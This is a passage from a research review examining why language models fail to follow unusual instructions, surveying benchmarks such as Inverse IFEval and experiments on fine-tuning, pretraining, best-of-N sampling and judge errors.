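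*Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023) used a related design on models ranging from an 80-million-parameter Flan-T5 to GPT-4. Its prompts rename the labels, sometimes to words unrelated to the task and sometimes to each other's names. According to a summary in *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), all the models failed when the labels were swapped. These models are old, but the design would work just as well on new ones, and combined with the first control it would answer most of the question for Qwen3.5.

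### Changed answers with room to reason

Murthy and colleagues at IBM Research ran a larger test in which the models could reason in writing before answering. They took multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions from five existing benchmarks and added simple instructions about the answer. A model might have to print the text of the correct option in capitals, print it backwards, add one to it if it is a number, or sort the incorrect options. The 19 models ranged from 1B to 405B parameters. A program, rather than a judge, compared each answer with the expected text.

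The table shows each model's accuracy (in per cent) when it only had to name the letter of the correct option, and the change in accuracy (in percentage points) under three kinds of instruction. The last column gives the average loss across all the kinds of instruction that change the answer, as a share of the original accuracy.

| Model | Letter only | Text instead of letter | Changing the text | Changing a number | Average loss |
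|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36 | −20 | −35 | −34 | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75 | −20 | −60 | −21 | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81 | −4 | −50 | −25 | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 83 | −7 | −39 | −41 | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81 | −4 | −32 | −32 | 36.2% |

The models had up to 1,024 tokens in which to find the answer and then change it, so the difficulty of doing both without writing out the steps can't fully explain failures like these. The models are from 2024, though, and the performance of newer ones would probably drop less.

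Printing the text of an option instead of its letter takes almost no skill. Murthy and colleagues found that some models ignored this instruction and kept printing letters, as you would expect from a learned default. Others reasoned without ever giving a final answer. Printing text backwards is harder because models often make mistakes with individual letters, so the 14B model's loss of 60 points on text changes may come largely from a missing ability.

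Murthy and colleagues used a program to sort the mistakes into knowledge errors, such as applying the instruction correctly to the wrong option, and instruction errors. It could classify about 80% of them. The largest models made few knowledge errors but still many instruction errors. The instruction errors include both right answers left in their original form and failed attempts to change them, such as alternating capitals that start with a small letter. Reporting these separately would show how often a model didn't try to follow the instruction and how often it tried and failed.

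Small and large models alike scored 5% to 20% lower when given an instruction that didn't apply than when simply asked to print the answer. For example, if a model is told to add one to a numeric answer and the answer is a word, it only has to print the word. A learned default doesn't explain the drop very well, because a model that gave its usual answer would mostly be right. The additional condition itself seems to make the task harder, even when the model doesn't have to do anything unusual.

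### The best of 32 attempts

Repeated sampling is another way to look for an ability that a model rarely uses. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1, 16 and 32 answers to each Inverse IFEval prompt from five models and counted only the best one (best-of-N). With one answer per prompt, the models' average scores across English and Chinese ranged from 45 (Kimi K2) to 65 (Doubao 1.6). With 32, four of the five models approached or passed 90. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark "lies within" the models' capability and that suitable further training could probably bring large gains.

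That conclusion is too strong. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that follows an instruction only 7% of the time therefore has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts, so it would usually get credit for the ability.

The actual models did much better than 7% on single answers, so a more realistic example needs higher scores. A model that always follows 60% of the prompts and follows each of the others 4.2% of the time would score about 62 with one answer, much like GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and 90 with the best of 32. A second model that follows 90% of the prompts about two times in three and never follows the rest would get the same two scores. The first model almost always fails on two fifths of the benchmark, while the second has a broad but unreliable ability.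 We can't tell from the overall scores which of the two the actual models resemble more.

The judge's mistakes can also inflate the score. If the judge wrongly passes 2% of noncompliant answers, a model that never complies would still pass at least once in 32 attempts on about 48% of prompts. For the first imaginary model, false passes alone would raise the score from 60 to 79. The 2% is a plausible guess based on the judges' reported accuracy of 98%, which doesn't separate false passes from false fails. The 48% also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge probably makes the same mistake on similar answers, so false passes would be concentrated on a few prompts with weak scoring rules and rarer elsewhere.

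For deliberately wrong answers, the judge made no errors on the 372 responses checked against human scores (two for each of 186 prompts), but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. At that rate, a model that never complies would pass 23% of the prompts with best-of-N sampling, which is much less worrying than 48%. However, Zhang and colleagues don't break the best-of-N results down by type, so we don't know how much sampling helped on the prompts where a default is the most convincing explanation.

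In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the same problem in programming, where answers are checked with unit tests that may miss a bug. Drawing more samples doesn't make a false pass less likely, so false passes limit a model's accuracy however many answers it generates. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that the gap between automatic and manual scores persisted as the number of samples grew, and that false positives were more common on harder problems.

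Adding more judges may not help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that language models used as judges can miss the same errors, so adding judges can even make a wrong answer more likely to pass. It also recommends measuring a judge's errors again whenever the model generating the answers changes. For Inverse IFEval, people would need to check a sample of the winning answers among the 32.

A rare success can show that a model has an ability if chance is unlikely to produce it. Picking the right letter once in 32 attempts doesn't show ability, because guessing would do better. But a paragraph with ten sensible pieces of advice and no list can't come about by chance in 32 attempts, so one such answer shows that the model can write the text. The remaining question is how often it will. Exact numbers of typos fall between these two cases, because a model that scatters typos at random will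 sometimes hit the right count.

### How reliable an ability should be

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model succeeds in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. This makes the required reliability explicit. Pass@k, the usual measure in mathematics and programming, is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, which is the same as best-of-N when every answer simply passes or fails. In one of the paper's tests on probability problems, a Qwen2.5-7B model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but the whole test set has only 30 different answers, so repeated guessing could produce this result.

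They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For k = 32, about 97% of the weight falls on thresholds below 10%. So the best-of-32 score mainly measures how many prompts a model follows at least a few per cent of the time.

Whether a model counts as having an ability can depend on the success rate required. On mathematics problems that differed from the training problems, the same Qwen2.5-7B model reached a 20% success rate on 14.9% of them and an 80% success rate on only 1.1%. After training with the most successful of the reinforcement learning methods compared, it reached those rates on 33.6% and 23.3% of the problems. Training therefore seems to have roughly doubled the range of problems the model could solve if the threshold is 20%, but to have created most of the ability if it is 80%.

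Some researchers accept larger samples. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) treats values of k from 2 to 32 as moderate and sees a risk of inflated scores only above that. Using such values is reasonable for comparing training methods, since a method that makes rare solutions more common is useful even if they stay rare. It is less suitable for deciding whether a model can follow an instruction, because a user normally sees one answer.

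For that purpose, a success rate of about 80% on single answers seems a fair requirement. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but it rules out lucky successes without requiring perfection. The evaluator should choose the prompt in advance or test it on new items, since the best of many prompts can also look good by luck. Small changes to the prompt that leave the task the same also shouldn't affect the success rate much. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested 46 models on slightly varied versions of IFEval prompts and found that they were often unreliable across the variants. A model that succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time is best described as having an unreliable ability. Below 20%, we need other evidence, such as quick improvement after a little retraining, to say that the model already had the ability.

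The requirement also has to allow for guessing. A random choice among four letters satisfies a request for a wrong option 75% of the time, so 80% would be barely better than chance. Subtracting the chance rate from the success rate and dividing by one minus the chance rate corrects for this, putting random picking at 0% and full compliance at 100%. After this correction, the 27B model scores between 83% and 98% on the six multiple-choice and sentiment datasets, so it clearly has the ability. The 9B model scores at most 60% on any of them and about zero on RACE-Middle. But these scores are averages over three wordings, and a model needs only one reasonable prompt to show an ability, so the 9B model might pass with the best of the three.

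Zhang and colleagues could apply the same standard to Inverse IFEval using the 32 answers per prompt they already have from each of the five models. They would only need to report how many of the 32 complied.

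## Does supervised fine-tuning cause the failures?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a model ignore an instruction it followed before. In the clearest experiment, two models learned to solve a puzzle using one set of command names, then kept using those names when the prompt gave new ones. It is harder to say whether the much broader SFT of a commercial assistant has the same effect, because the best before-and-after comparisons use tasks that only partly resemble the instructions in Inverse IFEval.

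### Why a model can reach a low loss without reading the whole prompt

SFT makes the reference answers more probable. In symbols, it minimises the loss

L(θ) = E[−log π_θ(y* | x)]

where x is a prompt, y* is its reference answer, π_θ(y* | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to that answer, and E stands for the average over the training examples. Two models that give the reference answers the same probabilities have the same loss, however differently they would behave on other prompts.

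In the card game General Points, for example, the player gets four cards and has to combine their values into an equation that equals 24, using each card once. The prompt gives the values of the jack, queen and king, and the answer lists the cards, their values and the equation. Suppose these three cards are worth 10 in every training prompt. For a jack, a 5, a 4 and a 7, a correct answer is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. If they are worth 5 in a new prompt, that equation is wrong, and a correct one is 4 × (7 − 5 ÷ 5).

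One model might look up the jack's value in the prompt, while another has learned that a jack is 10. They give the same answers to every training prompt, so their loss is the same. They also do equally well on held-out hands under the same rule, so distinguishing them requires a prompt with a different rule.

This argument shows that SFT allows a model to ignore the rule, but not that SFT makes it do so. The loss doesn't favour ignoring the rule, and whether the model does depends on how it behaved before training and which changes are easiest to learn. A chat model already tends to use written rules, so we might expect it to keep doing so. But training also strengthens any direct association between a jack and the number 10, and no training example penalizes the model when that association becomes stronger than the written rule.

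Varying the rule changes this. If half the prompts say that a jack is worth 10 and half say 5, a model that ignores the rule can do no better than give each value a probability of one half. Its average loss on the token for the jack's value is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, while a model that reads the rule can get close to zero. If only 1% of the prompts use the other value, the minimum loss from ignoring the rule is about 0.056. So a few unusual examples put only weak pressure on the model to read the rule, and a model that ignores it still gets 99% of the values right.

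### Training on one rule and testing on another

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on General Points with the jack, queen and king all worth 10, then tested it with them worth 11, 12 and 13. They started from a checkpoint that had already had some SFT and continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. More SFT lowered the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%.

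They also used a navigation task in which the model follows a written route through city streets. The training prompts allowed compass directions such as "north", while the test prompts allowed relative ones such as "left". More SFT reduced the share of correct steps in the test from 80.8% to 1.3%. Scores fell less when the two tasks used images instead of text descriptions, from 11.2% to 5.6% on the card game and from 35.7% to 2.5% on navigation.

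The navigation result is the stronger evidence for a learned default. The starting checkpoint chose most of the relative directions correctly, so it had the ability before the extra SFT. The card game is harder to interpret because no card was worth more than 10 in training, so the new rule also required arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. A model could read the rule correctly and still fail to find the equation.

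### Testing whether a model still follows the old rule

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of training with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a way that distinguishes failing at the task from ignoring the instruction. In their version of General Points, the models trained on 10,000 answers in which face cards counted as 10. The models then had to count all face cards as 5 or all as 7, so the values stayed within the familiar range.

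Their other task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The models trained on about 4,000 positions from small puzzles with a single box, each labelled with the correct move (up, down, left or right). The test puzzles were no harder, but the prompts renamed the moves as numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols, such as 1 for up and 2 for down.

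Lin and colleagues first measured validity, which is whether a response follows the new rule, even if it doesn't solve the problem. In Sokoban, a valid response uses one of the new names for the moves. In General Points, it gives the face cards their new value and contains a well-formed equation. Validity was high early in training and then dropped rapidly, except for Qwen on General Points, where it stayed moderate. The models were therefore following the new rules before they became good at the tasks.

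Next they built "fake environments", in which the prompt states a new rule but the program scores the response by the old one. A model that has lost the ability to play should do badly here too, whereas a model that ignores the new rule should do about as well as in ordinary play. The table gives success rates in per cent for models trained only on answers, without written reasoning. Ranges show how the rates vary across the new rules.

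| Task and model | Training prompts | Usual rule | New rule | New rule in the prompt, old rule in the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen | Fixed | 98 | 0 | 93 |
| Sokoban, Qwen | Varied | 91 | 84–92 | 0 |
| Sokoban, Llama | Fixed | 92 | 0 | 90 |
| Sokoban, Llama | Varied | 91 | 85–91 | 0 |
| General Points, Qwen | Fixed | 61 | 23–25 | 1 |
| General Points, Qwen | Varied | 78 | 70–71 | 0 |
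| General Points, Llama | Fixed | 71 | 0 | 68 |
| General Points, Llama | Varied | 82 | 64–72 | 0 |

After SFT on fixed prompts, both models solved Sokoban almost as often as usual when the scoring accepted the old action names, but never when it required the new ones. They still found the right move but wrote "up" where the prompt asked for "1". Llama did the same on General Points. This is a clear case of SFT creating a learned default.

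Qwen on General Points is an exception. It solved about a quarter of the problems under the new rule and almost none when the scoring used the old one, so it wasn't just following the old rule. Lin and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average over their tests, excluding the fake environment, and for Qwen this checkpoint may have been fairly early. But they also found that Qwen kept some success under new rules throughout training. The same data can evidently produce a strong default in one model and not in another, as we would expect if the loss allows a model to ignore the rule but doesn't require it to.

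### Repairing the failure with varied prompts

If fixed prompts cause the problem, varying them should remove it without any change to the training method. For Sokoban, Lin and colleagues replaced the four move names in each training example with random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. For General Points, they varied the values of the face cards during training, such as counting them all as 8, all as 9, or as 7, 8 and 9.

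After the repair, success on Sokoban with new names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, while success with the usual names fell by 7 points for Qwen and 1 point for Llama. On General Points, both models also improved under the usual rule. Success in the fake environments fell to zero because the models now followed the new rule even when the scoring penalized them for it.

Lin and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and added a penalty for moving the model's parameters far from their starting values. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved 48% to 67% of the Sokoban puzzles with new move names, though its success with the usual names fell to 77%. This fits the idea that the starting model could already read the new names and that unrestricted SFT overrode that ability. The penalty helped much less in General Points, where the best results under the new rules were around 20%, probably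 because Llama needed larger parameter changes to learn the game at all.

Fixed prompts also did less damage when the training answers included written reasoning. On General Points, models trained this way succeeded at least 90% of the time with the face cards worth 5 or 7. On Sokoban, their success rate with new names ranged from 21% to 80%. So training on a fixed prompt doesn't always teach a model to ignore it. The written reasoning may have helped because it starts by restating the rule, and the models were already good at copying rules from the prompt before training.

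Lin and colleagues also tested the rule from Chu and colleagues' card-game experiment, which makes face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Varied prompts barely helped models trained only on answers, with Qwen going from 6% to 7% and Llama from 0% to 6%. Models trained on written reasoning solved 86% of problems under the same rule. The answer-only models also solved only 2% to 4% of problems with the usual rule when at least one number was between 14 and 19. Much of the failure under Chu and colleagues' rule therefore seems to come from an inability to do the larger sums without written working, so the drop from 11.5% to 3.4% is weaker evidence of ignoring instructions than it first appears.

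### Changes during training

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested successive checkpoints on the card game, using the same Llama model and test rule as Chu and colleagues. The model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, and its accuracy under the unseen rule kept rising until about checkpoint 140. Accuracy then fell while the loss on new hands under the usual rule was still improving, so a developer tracking only that loss would miss the decline.

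Jin and colleagues call this forgetting and think the model loses some of its ability to reason about arithmetic. The validity results from Lin and colleagues suggest that at least part of the fall occurs because the model no longer applies the stated rule. Since the test rule uses numbers above 10, we can't determine from accuracy alone how much each cause contributes.

They also ran a less artificial test by training Qwen-2.5-7B on Open-R1, a collection of mathematics problems with long written reasoning. Its score on IFEval, the test of ordinary instruction following, fell from 61.4 at an earlier checkpoint to 52.1 at the end of SFT. The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B fell from 54.2 to 47.3. The earlier checkpoint had the best average on tests outside mathematics, so choosing it probably exaggerates the fall a little. These figures also do not show whether the models ended up worse than they were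 before any SFT.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems and tested them on other tasks during training. Qwen3-14B did worse on IFEval after one pass through the data than before training, but better after eight passes. Ren and colleagues argue that some reports of harm from SFT come from stopping training during this temporary dip. The table shows IFEval scores before training and at the end, for different kinds of solutions to the problems.

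| Training solutions | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.2 | 54.8 | 51.1 |
| Correct, with long reasoning | 68.9 | 56.6 | 46.9 |
| The same solutions with the long reasoning removed | 71.7 | 63.7 | 52.6 |
| Written by people, of mixed quality | 52.8 | 37.8 | 39.1 |

The effect of SFT on instruction following depends heavily on the answers in the data. Every row after the first uses the same SFT loss, yet the final scores for Qwen3-8B differ by 26 points. Human-written solutions lowered all three scores by 11 points or more, possibly because many are short and skip steps. Model-written solutions usually raised the scores, although the problems were all mathematical.

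This doesn't show that the drop in Sokoban is temporary, because Ren and colleagues tested ordinary instructions in other subjects and did not change a rule that had been constant in training. Longer training might help a model learn habits that carry over to other tasks, but if every prompt uses the same four move names, the model still has no need to read them. When Lin and colleagues trained for 15 passes, success with the new names rose briefly and then fell to near zero.

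### PaLM before and after instruction tuning

An older paper, *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023), compares models before and after SFT on many tasks instead of one. Its flipped-label test puts examples with reversed labels in the prompt. For instance, the prompt might label positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive", then give the model a new review to label.

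Answers were scored against the true labels, so a model that follows the reversed labels perfectly gets 0%, random guessing gets 50%, and a model that ignores the examples keeps its usual accuracy. The test covered six two-label classification tasks, including sentiment and hate speech detection. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label, and each task had 100 test items.

The accuracy of Google's PaLM, a base model, fell as low as 31%, which means it followed the reversed labels up to about 69% of the time. Flan-PaLM is the same model after SFT on a large collection of language tasks written as instructions. It did not follow the reversed labels more often than chance at any of its three sizes, from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters.

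The comparison isolates instruction tuning because each Flan-PaLM model started from the PaLM model of the same size and had no preference training. Wei and colleagues did not compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT, OpenAI's version trained to follow instructions, because they couldn't tell whether the two had the same base model or differed in other ways.

A second test makes a missing ability unlikely. Its labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", so a model could succeed only by learning from the examples which word went with which kind of text. Instruction tuning made the models better at this, and the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM of the same size by 9.6 percentage points. So Flan-PaLM could learn labels from examples, but did so less when the examples contradicted the labels' usual meanings.

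Wei and colleagues offer two explanations for this. Instruction tuning may make a model rely more on a label's usual meaning when it has one, or it may teach the model more about such meanings. Greater reliance seems the better explanation, because larger base models presumably know the meanings better than small ones, yet they followed reversed labels more often. It also fits the loss argument, since the labels in the tuning data kept their ordinary meanings and a model could often get the right answer from the meaning alone. Symbol tuning, a later method, changes this by training models on examples with arbitrary labels.

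These models are several generations old. Reversed examples are also not quite an atypical instruction, because the prompt never says that the labels are reversed. An assistant could reasonably treat the reversed labels as mistakes and give the true label, whereas a base model tends to continue the pattern in the prompt. Some of the difference between PaLM and Flan-PaLM may therefore come from how they interpret an ambiguous prompt.

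### Newer models before and after tuning

More recent comparisons show a similar shift when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (*Rewired or Gated?*, 2026) gave base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models a false statement, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and recorded how often the model's answer agreed with it. The base versions' answers agreed with a single false sentence 65% to 87% of the time, compared with 22% to 37% for the tuned versions.

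When the false claim came in a longer passage with invented supporting details, the difference nearly disappeared. The tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B accepted it more than 95% of the time, and the tuned Qwen-2.5-3B accepted it 88% of the time. So the models could still answer from the prompt after tuning, but the prompt had to contain more before they did.

Pandere and colleagues also studied the models' attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of the text to later ones. They ranked the heads by how much each one affected the choice between the prompt's answer and the remembered one. Mostly the same heads were important before and after tuning. Turning off five of the heads that promoted the prompt's answer sharply reduced how often the base models gave it, while turning off random heads in the later layers had almost no effect. Tuning seems to have adjusted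 how strongly existing parts of the model act, as we would expect if it had taught the model a default.

The result is limited evidence about SFT because the tuned versions had gone through everything their developers did after pretraining, which can include preference training. The prompt also didn't ask the models to accept the false statement, so rejecting it is arguably the better response. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), which compares more pairs of models, reports that base models generally follow a contradicting statement at least as often as their tuned versions. Qwen3-8B was an exception, with the tuned version agreeing with such statements 18.1% more than its base model.

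### Reliance on the prompt during broad SFT

The closest evidence about SFT of a general assistant comes from Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*. They tuned Llama, Mistral and Pythia models on general-purpose instruction datasets, including TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat, and measured during training how much the models relied on a passage that contradicted their knowledge. This reliance rose and then fell, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The card game showed a similar rise and fall, but here the training data covered many kinds of request.

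Their explanation extends the loss argument to prompts that do vary. The model can answer some training examples only by using the passage. These have a high loss at first, so early training teaches the model to attend to passages. In other examples, the passage repeats what the model learned in pretraining. Once the first group's loss is low, the model can still reduce its loss on the repetitive examples by relying more on what it learned in pretraining, which shifts attention away from the passage.

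Goyal and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for the fall in reliance on the passage. The models weren't just repeating facts learned during tuning, because reliance still fell when the training and test data shared no facts. Training examples without a passage weren't the only cause either, because reliance also fell when the models were trained only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that include one. Those examples do little to teach a model to use the passage if it could have answered without it.

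*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) notes that whether an example depends on its passage varies from model to model, because only a model that learned the answer in pretraining can answer without the passage. The same SFT dataset could therefore reduce reliance on the prompt more in a knowledgeable model than in a weaker one. SFT would then cause the change, but only because of what the model had already learned in pretraining.

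Goyal and colleagues also tried adding training examples whose passages contradict common knowledge. This helped only on tasks similar to the added ones. For example, question-answering examples with swapped names improved question answering but did not help with other conflicts between the prompt and the model's knowledge. The fix for Sokoban also worked with new move names, but those tests used the same puzzle and the same kind of change.

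### How far the narrow experiments apply to commercial assistants

A commercial assistant's SFT data contains many kinds of instructions, and a model that ignored them all would have a very high loss. Broad SFT therefore teaches models to use the instructions in their prompts, which training on one Sokoban prompt does not. That may be why even the worst model on Inverse IFEval followed about 30% of the prompts, while the models trained on fixed Sokoban prompts never used the new names successfully.

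But some features of the answers may hardly vary. If the training data contain no request for a wrong answer, a model that would obey such a request has the same loss as one that would answer correctly anyway. The same is true of requests for typos or for long advice without paragraphs. Whether the model complies then depends on how well its general tendency to follow instructions extends to a kind of request it hasn't seen. This would also help explain why a model can follow one type of unusual instruction well and another badly.

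Every General Points prompt also contains a sentence about the value of the face cards, and the model is trained on that sentence thousands of times without needing it. Ordinary SFT prompts don't usually include an instruction to answer correctly, so a request for a wrong answer is new text that the model has had less opportunity to learn to ignore. The narrow experiments therefore probably overstate the strength of the default that broad SFT would create on its own.

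The amount of contrary data also matters, but outsiders rarely know it. Including even a small share of unusual requests creates some pressure to follow them. Zhang and colleagues observe that annotators write to an idealised pattern. This makes a low share plausible, but we can't tell from it whether the share is zero, 1% or 5%.

Open model families such as OLMo and Tülu are well suited to a direct test because their developers release checkpoints from different stages of training. A researcher could measure the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR) on requests for wrong answers in the base model, using prompts written as text to continue, and then again after SFT and each later stage. A large rise from the base model to the SFT checkpoint on the same prompts would be good evidence that SFT created the default.

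To test whether the missing examples cause the failures, the researcher could then repeat the SFT, replacing a small share of the answers with responses to unusual requests. The test should include types of request that the new examples leave out. If the results are like those of Goyal and colleagues, training on deliberately wrong answers would help the model follow other requests for wrong answers but would do little to help it follow an instruction not to use paragraphs.

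## Do pretraining and other training stages cause them too?

Pretraining can make a model ignore an instruction even without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Base models have given the usual ending of a famous quotation when the prompt asked for a different one, and larger models did so more often. It is less clear that preference training causes such failures. There is a good argument that it strengthens habits a model already has, but its effect on atypical instructions is largely unmeasured.

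### Famous quotations and redefined symbols

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions. In five of the winning tasks, the prompt requires something that conflicts with a familiar fact, phrase or pattern.

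| Task | Example | Requested answer | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow | heavy | fonder |
| Redefine | Redefine π as 462. What is the first digit of π? | 4 | 3 |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence that contains the typo "prios" | prios | priors |
| NeQA | A beagle is not a type of: (A) dog, (B) pigeon | B | A |
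| Pattern Match Suppression | Alternate between A and B but end unexpectedly: A, B, A, B, A | A | B |

The test compares the probabilities a model gives to the two answers, so random guessing scores 50%. On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily as models got larger in most model families. On Redefine, the largest model did worse than the smallest in every family, and scored at or below chance in more than half of them. On NeQA, small models guessed, while larger ones tended to answer as if "not" were missing. NeQA takes its questions from OpenBookQA, one of the datasets on which Farajidizaji and Raina later asked models for incorrect options.

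Most of these models had only been pretrained, so SFT can't have caused their failures. They were GPT-2, GPT-3, Meta's OPT, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, Google's PaLM and one series from Anthropic.

These results seem to conflict with the flipped-label test, in which larger PaLM models were better at following reversed labels. But those prompts contained many examples of the new pattern, while Memo Trap gives a single instruction, and training only to predict text does little to make a model follow instructions. A small model may also succeed on Memo Trap without following the instruction, because it doesn't know the quotation and picks up "heavy" from the prompt. Resisting Correction is a fairer test for a base model because the prompt includes worked examples of exact copying. Larger base models still corrected the typo more often than small ones, though in some model families accuracy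 began to rise again with size.

The best evidence that pretraining causes the habit comes from testing models partway through it. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's base models at 15 points in pretraining, up to 400 billion tokens. On Memo Trap and Redefine, the larger models first improved and then got worse. These models had received no other training, so pretraining must have caused the decline. Nobody seems to have run the same test on requests for typos or for advice without paragraphs.

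Later training had mixed effects. On Resisting Correction, accuracy fell more steeply with size in Anthropic's preference-trained models and in OpenAI's FeedME models, which OpenAI fine-tuned on highly rated model-written samples. On Pattern Match Suppression, the only larger models that got any answers right were FeedME models and two versions of GPT-4. The comparison is a little unfair to the Anthropic models because they were designed for dialogue but were given plain text.

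### Newer models on the same tasks

Accuracy did not always keep falling as models grew. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that PaLM's accuracy rose again at the largest sizes on six of the 11 tasks, and that a single example in the prompt stopped the decline on all 11. On Memo Trap, however, the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest, and GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model.

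*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested current models on the 1,244 Redefine questions. GPT-6 Astra followed the new definition on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%. When the prompt left out the redefinition, both gave the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they were clearly using the definition when they had it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it on only 63.0%, not far above chance if the questions kept their original two options.

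So the failure is no longer universal, but it still occurs. The GPT results don't show which stage removed it, because these models are larger than the old ones and have had much more training after pretraining. Memo Trap is still in use. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) pairs each Memo Trap prompt with a version that leaves out the unusual ending, which makes it a paired-instruction test. However, scores for the newest models are hard to find.

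### Rules that GPT-4 understood but did not apply

A model might fail under a changed rule because it didn't understand the rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested for this. It changed a rule in each of 11 tasks, such as adding numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, and included a much easier question that depends on the same rule as a comprehension check. For base 9, the check asked for the next whole number after a given one. A model that understood the rule would answer that 10 follows 8.

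The table shows some of GPT-4's results, in per cent, when the prompt encouraged it to reason step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule, score | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting what a program does | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | Compass directions turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
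| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops trade places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Deducing a conclusion | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

The chess score of 53.6% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing, although GPT-4 could always give the new positions of the knights and bishops.

The scores alone don't prove a learned default, because GPT-4's wrong base-9 answers could have been correct base-10 sums or failed attempts to carry in base 9. Wu and colleagues also accept that some of the changed tasks may be harder.

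The drawing task gives a clearer case. GPT-4 had to write code that draws an object upside down, with an accompanying line moved to the opposite edge. It moved the line correctly, so it had understood the instruction, but it sometimes left the object (such as a house or a penguin) the right way up.

Indirect evidence also points to pretraining as a cause. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in writing about computers, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10. GPT-4 also did much better when north and south were swapped (71%) than when east and west were swapped (23%), and some plotting software flips the vertical axis. Performance seems to depend on how often a rule appears in text. SFT data could have a similar mix of rules, but pretraining data includes far more text about number bases and plotting.

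Separating the two would require running these tasks on a base model and on the same model after SFT. Wu and colleagues tested only closed models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2) because the open models they tried followed instructions too poorly for their answers to be scored. Open models have improved a great deal since 2023, so their answers could probably be scored now.

### Football with absurd rules

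*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) uses a task so easy that missing ability is an unlikely explanation for failure. A model reads the commentary on a penalty shootout with five shots per team and says who won. In some versions, a team scores by missing the net, or the team with the fewest points wins. Others change only the description, so teams win ice cream instead of points, or shoot a net at a ball. Each of 14 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, answered 100 prompts per version and could write out its reasoning.

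The two models designed for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama-based model from Nvidia, got everything right. The other 12 averaged about 96% under normal rules, 89% when misses scored points and 93% when the fewest points won. Changing the story to involve ice cream made no difference. These models evidently have more trouble with a change in what counts as success than with a change in the story, but the effect is modest and uneven. Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% to 48% when misses scored, which accounts for about two fifths of the 12 models' total drop under that rule.

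Albright and colleagues introduce the test to detect reliance on real-world expectations, but they concede that the models may have made mistakes by chance. The models they could examine were less certain when they were wrong, which doesn't suggest a strong default toward the normal rules.

When misses score, the normal rule gives the wrong winner in every match except a draw. If every shot has an even chance of going in, about 25% of matches are draws, so a model that always used the normal rule would score about 25%. Gemma's 48% could come from using the normal rule some of the time or from miscounting. Counting how many of its wrong answers name the team that would have won under normal rules would help distinguish the two. If nearly all of them do, the cause is a default, but the count wouldn't identify which training stage produced it, because none of the 14 models was a base model.

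### Questions whose obvious answer is wrong

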